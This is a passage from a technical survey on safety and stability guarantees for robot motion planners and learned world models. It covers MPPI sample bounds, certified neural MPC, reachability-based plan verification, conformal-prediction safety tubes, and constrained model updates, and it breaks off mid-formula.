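Honda listed closed-loop stability of sampling planners as an open problem, and several theorems from 2026 solve parts of it. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, compare the plan that MPPI finds with $M$ samples with the plan it would find with infinitely many. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by at most

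$$4\,u_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{n}{M\delta}}\; e^{C^2/(2\lambda^2)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of control values in a plan, $u_{\max}$ the largest size of each value, and $C$ the highest cost that a plan can have.

For a plan of ten control values between −1 and 1, the formula requires 4.3 million samples to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 99% probability if $\lambda = C$, and 13 billion if $\lambda = C/3$. Lei and colleagues also give a sharper bound that depends on how much the costs vary. Even with this bound, a low temperature brings the plan closer to the optimum but makes the sampling error harder to control.

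For their optimality result, they assume that each state has a single best plan and that plans far from it have clearly worse objective values, which excludes the robot in front of the obstacle. They also treat the planning model as the true system. Under these and some further conditions, they prove that the robot keeps returning to a neighbourhood of its target.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, make a stronger assumption, that an exact MPC controller would stabilise the robot. They prove that if MPPI approximates this controller closely enough, it will also, with high probability, stabilise the robot for a limited period. An engineer still has to show that an exact controller that stabilises the robot exists.

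Other theorems show why a search can fail even with a perfect model. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that MPPI needs exponentially many samples to find a low-cost plan for certain unstable linear systems. In the corridor, a random steering error in the first step of a 20-step plan grows sixfold by the end. The paper proposes adding feedback to the samples. Feedback also kept the corridor robot's tube narrow.

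*IMWM* includes a bound on success that doesn't depend on the model's training. If only one in a million random sequences reaches the goal, 9,000 independent draws will include such a sequence less than 1% of the time. In one of the search failures that Jia and colleagues found on PushT, the model correctly predicted that the chosen plan would fail.

### Replacing the search with a network

Designers sometimes replace the search with a network simply to save time. The planner in *Beyond Action Prediction* uses a network that infers each action from the current and desired latent states, so a plan takes 5 model calls instead of 45,000. Its average success rate on three simulated tasks was 82.5%, compared with 69.3% for CEM on the same model. But the method does not bound the network's errors.

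Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, show how to obtain such a bound for a network that imitates an MPC controller. They first fix $\varepsilon$, the largest permitted difference between the network's action and the MPC controller's, then design the MPC controller to tolerate it. If a unit change in the action changes the next state by at most $L_u$, the imitation error shifts the next state by at most $L_u\varepsilon$. The MPC design treats this shift as an additional disturbance and tightens its constraints to allow for it. If the network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the MPC controller everywhere, it inherits that controller's recursive feasibility and stability.

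To keep the network within $\varepsilon$, Alsmeier and colleagues cover the state space with training points. Let $\varepsilon_D$ be the largest error at those points, and $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers. At a distance $r$ from a training point, the error is at most $\varepsilon_D + (L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,r$. Every state therefore needs a training point within

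$$r = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}} .$$

Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the control input's range, and the formula gave a distance of 0.006. Covering the region took 6.4 million training points, each of which required solving an MPC problem. In 100 runs of 160 decisions each, the network never violated a constraint, and its largest error was 0.0009. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC solver. Its slowest decision took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 86 for the solver.

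A simulated drone that moves only up and down also had no violations. The tube had no feedback in this design and widened throughout the plan. By step 29, the safety margins took up 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the speed range.

The proof requires that:

- the equations of motion are known and smooth, and all other disturbances have a known bound;
- the MPC problem has a terminal set and a backup controller that tolerate the imitation error;
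- the MPC solution varies smoothly with the state, except on a set of states with zero volume;
- every state outside that set has a close enough training point in the same smooth region;
- the Lipschitz constants are true upper limits.

The reactor example only partly meets the last condition. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's constant during training, but estimated the controller's constant from slopes at 10,000 points, which could miss a steeper slope elsewhere. They also acknowledge that dense coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a point and its nearest training point lie in the same smooth region.

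Jumps in the correct action are a more basic problem, because a continuous network can't reproduce them. If the correct action changes from −1 to 1 at some position, the network must be wrong by about 1 on at least one side. A designer can avoid the jump by having the robot always pass the obstacle on the left, though this sometimes makes the route longer.

The number of training points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The reactor needed about 50 points per variable, and the same density for a quadcopter with 12 variables would take $2 \times 10^{20}$ points. Covering a latent state of 192 numbers this way is infeasible.

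Where the conditions hold, the network satisfies premise 3 because it needs only a short, fixed computation to produce its answer. The terminal set satisfies premise 4. Premises 1, 2 and 5 (accurate state measurements, a bound on the model's error and unchanged conditions) remain assumptions.

### Verifying the plan instead of the planner

Checking a finished plan is much easier than predicting which plan a search will return. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use this to obtain proofs for generative models that produce whole trajectories and are far too large to verify directly. Some are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a trajectory step by step. One is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that generates waypoints from an image and a written instruction.

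A small tracking network then steers the robot along the plan. It typically has two hidden layers of 8 units and receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few planned states. For one fixed plan, the tracking network and the equations of motion form a single function over all 100 time steps that does not include the planner. Nath and colleagues use linear relaxation to bound this function for every starting state in a small box and every disturbance within a given limit, which gives a box around the robot's possible states at each step. If all these boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the robot reaches the goal safely.

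| Robot | Dynamics | Length of plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (a simple wheeled robot) | Equations | 10 s | 101 s |
| Unicycle | Neural network | 10 s | 52 s |
| Planar quadcopter, 6 state variables | Equations | 5 s | 123 s |
| Planar quadcopter, 6 state variables | Neural network | 5 s | 60 s |
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | Equations | 5 s | 2,153 s |

Verifying a five-second flight plan for a quadcopter takes two minutes, which is too slow to do in flight. Nath and colleagues therefore verify plans in advance and store those that pass. During operation, the planner proposes a plan, and the robot follows the most similar stored one. The proof covers only the stored plan, which may differ noticeably from the proposal.

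They calculate how large the library must be for deterministic dynamics. If a fraction $p$ of the planner's samples would be close enough to the proposed plan, and all of these can be verified, then $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ samples include at least one of them with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 92 samples, or about three hours of verification for the planar quadcopter. New obstacles don't require repeating the verification, and checking the stored boxes against them took 0.12 seconds in one test.

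Unverified plans were often unsafe. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model for the planar quadcopter, 78.5% were safe when the robot executed them without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when it used the tracking network. Only 16% of 50 simulated runs with plans from the vision-language model were safe, even with tracking. The stored plans were provably safe from every starting state in the chosen box.

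In another test, a million random simulations of one plan produced seven collisions. The reachable boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method rejected the plan without having to find a collision. But an overlap doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the boxes can contain states the robot never reaches.

A physical wheeled robot stayed inside its boxes in both demonstrations. The proof takes the equations of motion, the disturbance limit and the obstacle positions as given. It relies on premises 1, 2 and 5. It establishes premise 3 because a verified plan is ready before the robot moves. It covers premise 4 only up to the end of the plan, so the robot also needs a way to stay safe at the goal.

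### Reachable sets inside the search

A faster check can run during planning. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, compute reachable sets for the action sequences that a sampling planner considers. Each calculation starts from a box around the estimated state and passes it through the learned dynamics model one step at a time. The planner then minimises

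$$\text{predicted cost} + C \times \text{constraint violation of the reachable set} ,$$

where $C$ is a chosen penalty weight.

In a benchmark using a network with three hidden layers of 96 units and a horizon of 10 steps, the calculation was about 100 times faster than CROWN, the linear relaxation method it builds on. Much of this speed comes from bounding the steps one at a time instead of all together, which makes the sets slightly larger. Bounding a simulated swarm of six quadcopters with 72 state variables over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds. On a physical Kuka arm that pushed a T-shaped block, the planner ran about 10 times a second.

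The penalty doesn't rule out unsafe plans. Suppose $C = 20$, one plan has cost 10 and a violation of 0.1, and a safe plan has cost 15. The first plan scores 12, so the planner chooses it over the safe one. If every candidate is unsafe, the planner still returns one. An engineer can prevent this by checking the final plan separately and rejecting it if any violation remains. The check must be run on the exact plan the robot executes. The released planners that Tian and colleagues tested return the mean of the last distribution, which may not be among the sequences the search evaluated.

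A more serious limitation is that the calculation omits the model's error. Shen and Chou write, "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". If the model overestimates how well the robot brakes, the computed reachable set can stop short of a wall that the robot actually hits. They suggest adding calibrated error bounds to the sets.

Long plans and contact between objects also cause difficulties. For continuous-time control of a quadcopter, 42% of the long-horizon calculations produced infinitely large sets. Splitting the starting box into eight parts reduced this to 24%.

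For premise 3, the method therefore supplies only a quick check of candidate plans, and an engineer has to add the fallback. The starting box allows for small measurement errors, but it can't restore information that premise 1 requires and the state estimate lacks. Premises 2, 4 and 5 have to come from elsewhere.

### Safety without the best plan

Once a robot has one valid plan, recursive feasibility lets it store the rest of that plan, extended by one step of the backup controller, as a fallback for the next decision. As long as the error bound holds, the robot can stay safe whatever search it uses, including CEM or MPPI. It checks each new plan against the tightened constraints and the terminal set, switches to the plan if it passes in time, and otherwise continues with the stored one. The search can be random, stop early or return an unusable plan, because the robot never executes an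 unchecked plan. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the stored plan both as a starting point for the search and in the proof, which also covers plans that aren't optimal. This supplies premises 3 and 4, provided someone can find a terminal set. The check itself depends on premises 1, 2 and 5.

A robot can also store safe actions instead of a plan. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot arm that learned motions from human demonstrations. They divide the hand's possible positions and speeds into cells and calculate which accelerations lead safely from each cell to the goal under any disturbance within a given limit. A supervisor then replaces any command that could take the hand out of the cells from which it can safely reach the goal.

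In 300 simulated trials, the arm never hit an obstacle, but it failed to complete the task in 13, mainly because it ran out of time or exceeded a joint limit. The cells describe only the hand, so the proof doesn't cover the joints. With a comparison method based on Lyapunov and barrier functions, the arm hit an obstacle in 18% of trials. For moving obstacles, the supervisor recalculates the cells during operation, and if it finds no safe set in time, it may pass an unchecked command to the robot.

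A robot whose stored plan is to brake and stand still is safe, but it may remain in front of the wall forever if every search fails. To guarantee that it reaches its target, the robot must also adopt a new plan only if its cost is no higher than that of the stored plan.

The corridor robot shows why this works. Let the cost of a plan be the sum of the sideways offsets along it, plus five times the final offset. With the backup controller and no disturbance, each offset is 0.8 times the previous one, so the current offset and all later ones add up to five times the current one. The backup plan therefore costs 1 when the offset is 0.2. After one step, the offset is 0.16 and the remaining plan costs 0.8. In general, the cost of the stored plan falls at every step by at least the current offset. This cost is therefore a Lyapunov function for the extended state, and the robot approaches the centre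 line even if no search ever succeeds.

Control engineers summarise this as "feasibility implies stability". *Suboptimal nonlinear moving horizon estimation* (2021) extends the principle to estimating a system's state. The stability and robustness results also hold for the controllers in *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021), whose optimiser will often find nothing better than the stored plan.

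The robot loses any guarantee of near-optimal performance. If its steering can't exceed 0.06, the best plan from an offset of 0.2 costs 0.56, and the backup plan costs almost 80% more. The loss bound for planning with an imperfect model is $2g + \eta$, where $\eta$ is how much more the chosen plan costs than the cheapest one, according to the model. Even with a perfect model, where $g = 0$, $\eta$ can be as large as 0.44 here while the robot still satisfies every condition of the safety and stability proofs.

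## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

A tube or a verified plan protects the physical robot only if there is a known bound on the model's error. Physics rarely provides one for a neural network, and smoothness assumptions can fail, for example at a patch of oil. Conformal prediction instead uses the model's errors on held-out runs to compute a bound that holds for a new run with a chosen probability.

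### From recorded runs to a tube

Suppose the robot in the corridor has 99 recorded runs that nobody used for training. For each run $i$, the model predicts the sideways offset $\hat x_h$ at steps $h = 1, \dots, H$, and the recording contains the true offset $x_h$. The run's score is its largest normalised error,

$$R_i = \max_{h} \frac{|x_h^{(i)} - \hat x_h^{(i)}|}{\sigma_h} ,$$

where $\sigma_h$ is a typical size of the error at step $h$, which the engineer fixes in advance from training data. Without this division, the late steps, where errors are largest, would decide almost every score.

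For $n$ runs and a risk of $\alpha$, the engineer sets the threshold $q$ to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 99 runs and a risk of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. The tube around a new prediction allows an error of up to $q\,\sigma_h$ at step $h$. If $q = 1.5$ and $\sigma_h$ grows from 1 to 10 centimetres, the half-width of the tube grows from 1.5 to 15 centimetres.

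The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run leaves their joint probability unchanged. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. With 90% probability it is among the lowest 90, and so is at most $q$. Since the score is the run's largest normalised error, the robot stays inside the tube at every step whenever the score is at most $q$.

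The model doesn't have to be accurate, smooth or small, because a bad model just results in a wide tube. But the number of runs limits how low a risk an engineer can choose. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the required score is beyond the largest one, and the tube becomes infinitely wide. A risk of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and a risk of 0.1% at least 999.

### What the probability covers

The 90% is a probability over the calibration set and the new run together. If many engineers each recorded 99 runs, built a tube and tried one new run, about 90% of them would see the robot stay inside their tube. But any one engineer might record 99 unusually easy runs and get a tube that is too narrow.

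*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a known formula for the risk that remains with one fixed calibration set. If the runs are independent, this risk follows a beta distribution. With 99 runs and a nominal risk of 10%, about one calibration set in twenty leaves a true risk above 15%. With larger sets, the risk varies less from one set to another. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) uses 2,500 simulated runs and takes the 101st largest score as the threshold. The risk is then 4.04% on average, and at most 4.71% for 95% of possible calibration sets.

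The probability is also an average over situations, so it may not hold for each state. If nine runs in ten start slowly and one starts fast, the tube can hold in every slow run and fail in every fast one. The same applies when the camera can't show how fast the robot is moving. The scores include the errors this missing information causes, which is an advantage over proofs that need premise 1, but the fast robots may still account for all the failures.

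### One risk for the whole run

An engineer could also calibrate each step separately. With 20 steps and a 5% risk at each, the robot leaves the tube at some point in 64% of runs if the misses are independent. The probability of at least one miss is never larger than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), so the engineer can keep the total risk to at most 5% without assuming independence by allowing each step a risk of 0.25%. The smallest usable calibration set then grows from 19 runs to 399.

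Scoring the whole run avoids this waste, because a run that goes wrong at ten steps counts only once. Calafiore compared the two approaches on a simulated linear system with 15 steps and two state variables. When the disturbances at different steps were strongly correlated, the total width of the whole-run tube was 35.5% smaller than that of the tube from separate steps. New runs left the whole-run tube 3.9% of the time and the other tube 0.8% of the time, both below the 5% target.

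The controller gained less than one would expect from the tube widths. It found a valid plan from 407 of 475 starting states with the whole-run tube and from 395 with the other tube. Calafiore had to widen the calibrated tube before using it, because recursive feasibility requires the margins to be consistent from one step to the next. For the corridor robot, a first margin of 0.01 requires a second of at least 0.018, but calibration might give only 0.012 because two large errors rarely occur together.

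Replanning causes a bigger problem, since the guarantee covers a single plan. Calafiore bounds the risk of a whole deployment by adding up the risks of its plans. The simulated controller made 35 plans per run, and 35 times 4.71% is 165%, so the bound guarantees nothing, although none of the 40 runs violated a constraint. A robot that plans 40 times a second makes 144,000 plans in an hour. Guaranteeing a total risk of at most 1% for that hour by this method would take about 14.4 million calibration runs. Calafiore suggests a backup controller for indefinite safety, but the proof that it works assumes a hard limit on the disturbance, which calibration does not provide.

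### JEPA-Shield

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) combines whole-run calibration with a latent world model. In simulation, a car or a tractor with a trailer has to park using images from an overhead camera. LeWorldModel predicts the future latent states, and a small network converts them into positions and headings, so the errors are in metres and degrees. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image. With 1,000 held-out runs and a risk of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

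The planner works much like MPPI, with six rounds of 640 action sequences for the tractor and trailer. For each sequence, a shield keeps the longest opening part after which the vehicle could still brake to a standstill with the whole tube clear of danger, and replaces the rest with braking. It then checks the final average in the same way, because an average of safe plans can be unsafe.

There were no violations in 288 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The tractor and trailer parked successfully in 82.3% of their trials. The success rate fell to 72.9% when the shield checked only the predicted path, without a tube. Without the shield, 60.4% of the trials succeeded and 34.4% ended in a collision, a jackknifed trailer or a vehicle outside the permitted area.

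The theorem applies to one plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, whereas the simulated vehicles in these trials replanned every 0.2 seconds. One successful manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, each with a nominal 5% risk. The calibration covers errors in the predicted motion but not errors in the map of unsafe areas. The theorem also does not cover the time between checks, which are 0.2 seconds apart.

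### The planner selects the plan it executes

Kim and colleagues calibrated on actions recorded from experts and other controllers, but the planner executes a plan chosen for its low predicted cost. They state that their guarantee doesn't hold for all candidate plans at once, and that it applies to the selected plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

That condition can fail completely. Suppose the robot in front of the wall compares 100 plans, and the tube is wrong for five of them because the model overestimates how well the robot can brake late. The bound is correct for a plan picked at random, which leaves the tube 5% of the time. But the late-braking plans also have the lowest predicted cost, so the planner always picks one of them and the robot leaves the tube every time, despite the bound.

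One could demand a tube that holds for every candidate simultaneously. A CEM search with 30 rounds of 300 sequences has 9,000 candidates. Under the union bound, a total risk of 5% leaves each candidate a risk of

$$\frac{0.05}{9{,}000} \approx 0.0000056 ,$$

and a risk that small takes about 180,000 calibration runs. At ten seconds per run, the robot would have to drive for 500 hours, and the single worst run would set the width of the tube.

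Even this would not be enough, because the search is adaptive. The union bound allows the candidates to depend on one another, but each must still be exchangeable with the calibration runs. An engineer can ensure exchangeability for the first 300 candidates by drawing the calibration actions from the planner's starting distribution. From the second round on, CEM samples from a distribution fitted to the plans with the lowest predicted costs. These may well be the plans whose costs the model underestimates most, and the calibration runs were not selected this way.

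Calibrating on selected plans takes less data. For each calibration case, the engineer runs the complete search, lets the robot execute the winning plan and scores the result. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, so is its winning plan, and 19 runs are again enough for a risk of 5%. However, the robot has to execute unprotected plans during calibration. The planner also must not use the finished tube in its search, because it would then select plans differently than it did during calibration.

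An engineer could get around this by using the tube only to accept or reject the winning plan. The 5% is then a share of all winning plans, not of the accepted ones. If the check accepts one plan in ten, up to half of the accepted plans could leave the tube.

### Scoring the worst plan for each problem

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, make the selection harmless by changing the score. They calibrate over planning problems, each with its own obstacles, starting state and goal. The score of a problem is the largest error of any plan that solves it according to the model:

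$$R = \sup_{\text{plans}} \; \max_t \lVert x_t - \hat x_t \rVert .$$

The threshold $q$ then bounds the error of all these plans at once, with the chosen probability over problems. The plan must stay at least $q$ from every obstacle and end at least $q$ inside the goal region. The planner can use any method to choose among such plans, because the bound holds even for the plan with the largest error.

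Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a problem usually has infinitely many solutions. Natraj and colleagues approximate it with 10 plans from a random tree search on each of 100 problems. An eleventh plan from the same search would have a one-in-eleven chance of having a larger error than any of the other ten. A planner that optimises against the model could find a plan with a much larger error. The proof applies to the exact score, so the approximation has no strict guarantee.

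The bound performed well in simulation. One test used a car that drives 5% to 20% slower than its model predicts. After 15 units of straight driving, the slowest car is 3 units behind its prediction, a large error for a goal region with a radius of 5. Another test used a quadrotor with six state variables, a neural network model and random disturbances. When Natraj and colleagues asked for 90% reliability, all the plans that the planner returned succeeded, compared with about 55% for a planner that ignored the model's error.

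These percentages exclude problems for which the planner found no plan. They are also averages, and Natraj and colleagues stress that their guarantee does not apply to each task individually. A very cluttered room may be much riskier than the average problem.

### Planning beyond the calibration data

A robot sometimes has to cross a region where it has few recordings or none. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, handle this with weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state and action. A calibration point at distance $d$ counts as $\rho^{d}$ points, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. For a single prediction, the true error lies within the bound with a probability of at least

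$$1 - \alpha - \sum_i w_i\, D_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the normalised weight of calibration point $i$. The number $D_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if point $i$ and the new point traded places. Under exchangeability it is zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues bound $D_i$ by assuming that the scores are independent and that their distribution changes by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of distance. The second assumption replaces the smoothness assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. It is also hard to satisfy for the deterministic systems in the theorem, because the total variation distance between two fixed errors is 1 unless they are identical.

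Even where the assumption holds, the loss adds up quickly. Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead and allow a risk of $0.1/15$ at each step, for a total of 10%. Drift adds at most $2\epsilon d$ to the risk at each step, where $d$ is the weighted average distance to the calibration points. To keep this addition within another 10% over the 15 steps, $\epsilon d$ has to stay below about 0.0033. A further term covers the width of the tube, and every replanning step adds its own risk.

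The bound can also become infinite far from the data. For a risk of $0.1/15$, the bound is finite only if the weights of the calibration points sum to at least 149. If $\rho$ were 0.5, each point at a distance of 5 would have a weight of 1/32, so the robot would need almost 4,800 points at that distance.

In simulation, the method succeeded more often than ordinary MPC, which plans without a margin. In one test, a car had to cross a region where steering and friction differed from its training data. The method succeeded in all 10 runs, compared with 8 for ordinary MPC and 9 for a bound that was the same everywhere. In another, a quadcopter with 12 state variables had to fly around a sphere with an unfamiliar downward pull near its surface. The method completed 8 of 10 flights, and ordinary MPC completed 4.

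The bounds were less reliable. In another test outside the training region, the car's true errors lay outside the predicted bounds until the car had collected data in that region. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding such data may violate the independence assumption.

### When a new controller changes the data

Using calibration results to change the controller can also invalidate the guarantee. An engineer might record runs with one controller, compute a tube from them and install a new controller that avoids the tube. The new controller takes the robot to different states, and people or other robots react to it differently, so the calibration runs no longer represent the conditions in which the robot operates.

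Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that predict one another's paths and plan around them. Only one vehicle used calibrated margins in the two-vehicle test, while all three used them in the three-vehicle test. A miss is a prediction whose error exceeded the margin.

| | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
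|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained in rounds | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the margins far too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, it made them too narrow, and the miss rate was four times the target. Collisions were still rare, at 2.3%, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a collision. The miss rate is per prediction, so the share of runs with at least one miss may have been much higher.

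Binny and Dixit address this by repeating the calibration with the new controller until the margins stop changing. They prove that this converges if the whole loop is a contraction. For example, if widening the margin by 10 centimetres changes the next calibrated margin by 5, later changes will be 2.5 centimetres, then 1.25, and so on. If it changes the next margin by 12 centimetres, the process may never settle. A planner that switches from passing on the left to passing on the right can violate the contraction condition. In the three-vehicle test, the margins from recalibration alone began to change again beyond four rounds.

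This proof gives safety only after convergence. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe. They assume that changing the robot's actions by some amount changes the other agents' paths by at most $\beta$ times that amount. If $q_j$ is the calibrated margin under the current plan $\pi_j$, the next plan needs a margin of

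$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\, \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert .$$

The formula is circular, because the next plan depends on its own margin. If the plan changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the margin, and $\kappa = \beta L$ is below 1, there is an explicit solution. When $q_j$ is smaller than the old margin $r_j$, it is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa} .$$

If the old margin is 2 metres, the calibrated margin is 1 metre and $\kappa = 0.5$, the next margin is 1.33 metres. The robot reduces its margin only part of the way to the calibrated value, and then calibrates again.

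A simulation of a robot and a pedestrian shows why this caution is necessary. The robot starts with a very wide margin and stays far away, so the pedestrian walks almost straight and the predictions are accurate. If the robot adopts the small calibrated margin at once, it comes close and the pedestrian swerves, which the predictor fails to forecast. The share of runs inside the tube fell to almost zero in the early rounds with this naive recalibration, but stayed at or above the 90% target when the extra term was included, while the margin shrank to 0.78.

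The guarantee requires a starting margin known to be safe and a valid $\beta$, which describes how people react to robots. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe how to estimate $\beta$ from data, but the estimate can be too low. Each round's guarantee holds with 95% confidence over its calibration data, so over 20 rounds the union bound gives no assurance that all of them are safe.

They also tested a quadcopter flying among five others, where every method avoided all collisions. The other quadcopters had themselves learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour in response to the margin. The convergence theorem requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, so it doesn't cover this test, which used $\kappa = 0.6$. The margin still shrank from 8 metres to about 1.

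### When the surroundings change

Other changes, such as denser traffic or worse visibility, have nothing to do with the robot. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the robot can observe a number that describes the change. In their simulation, this is the average sideways speed of two other vehicles in a corridor. They train a diffusion model to generate typical prediction errors for any value of that number. During operation, the robot measures the current value, generates 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors and calibrates on them.

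Synthetic errors are easy to generate, but the model that generates them may be wrong. The guarantee therefore requires a limit $r$ on the distance between the distributions of synthetic and true scores. Under one of the distances that Rahaman and colleagues use, this limit means that moving each synthetic score by at most $r$ can produce the true distribution. Raising the threshold by $r$ then restores the guarantee.

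They tested ten changed environments, five of which the diffusion model had not seen in training. With the correction, the prediction regions reached the 90% target in all ten. Regions calibrated on the original data, or on synthetic data without the correction, did not. Replanning still prevented many collisions when the regions were wrong, because the robot could react to what the other vehicles actually did.

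The hard part of this method is estimating $r$. Rahaman and colleagues use data recorded in the changed environment or, if there is no such data, data from neighbouring environments. If an oil patch didn't affect the measured number, the robot's $r$ would be too small. Generating the errors and planning took less than half a second per step, which may still be too slow for a controller that acts eight times a second. Rahaman and colleagues leave reactions to the robot's own behaviour to future work.

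### Correcting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether and adjusts the bound after each error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a safety filter on a latent world model. A network estimates how safe the planner's action is, and one step later the filter computes a second estimate using the new image. If the first estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the filter records a miss. It then updates the risk level that determines the margin:

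$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t) ,$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\lambda$ the step size. With a target of 5% and $\lambda = 0.1$, a miss lowers the risk level by 0.095 and widens the margin. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.005, so 19 good steps cancel one miss.

This rule limits the average miss rate for any sequence of events, even if the floor gets wet or other agents react. If the risk level starts at 5%, the rate over the first 1,000 steps is at most 6.05%, and the limit approaches 5% as the run gets longer. In simulations with a car and in a standard navigation task, the filter led to fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

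But the misses can come in a row. After 1,000 steps without a miss, the risk level has risen to 5.05, and the filter adds no margin while the level is above 1. Bringing the level back down would take at least 43 misses, or more than a second of driving at 40 decisions a second.

The filter also compares the network's estimate with a later estimate from the same network, not with what happened. If the latent state omits a hidden danger, both estimates can agree until the robot fails. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. A robot that hits the wall once in 1,000 steps could have a miss rate of 0.1%, far below the 5% limit the filter is meant to ensure.

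## Proofs for models that are updated during operation

Adaptive conformal inference changes only a safety margin. Some robots also update the model itself while they run, which can greatly improve its predictions on a wet floor but can invalidate a proof.

### What an update does to a proof

Suppose the robot in the corridor steers back by $k$ times its offset, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (1.1 - k)\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.01 .$$

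With $k = 0.3$, the offsets up to 0.2 form an invariant set. If a learning rule lowers $k$ to 0.1, an offset of 0.2 can grow to 0.21, so the set is no longer invariant. An update can also invalidate a model's error bound. If the old model was wrong by at most 0.01 and an update shifts its predictions by up to 0.02, the only bound that follows for the new model is 0.03, even if the update made the model more accurate.

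A proof remains valid when the learned model is updated if that model is used only to compute the cost and a separate, fixed model checks the constraints, as in the controllers of Aswani and colleagues. The fixed model's error bound must then cover all the conditions the robot operates in, such as both wet and dry floors.

Another option is to restrict the updates. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) computes a region of weights that all provably satisfy a specification, and moves any update that leaves the region back into it. For the corridor robot, whose steering can't exceed 0.06, the region is $0.15 \le k \le 0.3$. If a gradient step would set $k$ to 0.4, the robot uses 0.3 instead. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to policies, so that a robot learning a new task stays provably safe on the old one.

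Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling tested their method on benchmarks that include fine-tuning foundation models, so it may be feasible for large networks. But simple interval bounds get looser with every layer, which shrinks the region they can certify. The region is also certified only for the old specification. If the offset starts to grow by 20% per step instead of 10%, $k = 0.2$ is still inside the region but no longer keeps the robot within 0.2.

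### Fitting a code, or making the goal look reachable

Two methods from October 2026 adapt world models in very different ways. *T2-z* uses a network built on a video model with 5 billion parameters. When adapting to a new environment, it freezes the network and fits only a code of 32 numbers, which the network receives as an extra input. During training, each environment has its own code, and the method alternates between improving the network and improving the codes. Nobody specifies what the codes mean, but they come to reflect properties such as friction and mass. In a new environment, the robot first takes one or two random actions. Forty gradient steps then find the code that best explains the outcome, and the robot uses this code to compare further actions before choosing one.

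Average success rose from 37.9% to 74.2% in seven simulated settings, and from 26.5% to 70.8% in four physical tasks, such as closing a door with a spring of unknown stiffness. Adapting some of the network's weights to the same interactions gave success rates of 44.8% and 44.0%, respectively. In the friction task, success fell from 72% to 24% when the method fitted a larger, 3,072-number input instead of the code.

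Frozen weights make a proof easier because a verifier could treat the code as another input and prove a property for every code in a box. The robot could then change codes within that box without a new proof. However, the network is far too large for current verifiers to cover such a region, and no theorem ensures that any code describes the new environment accurately. The random actions at the start also need a safeguard, because the robot takes them before it knows how well it can brake.

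The optimistic method in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* changes the weights. After each executed step, it lowers the sum

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, \mathcal L_{\text{plan}} .$$

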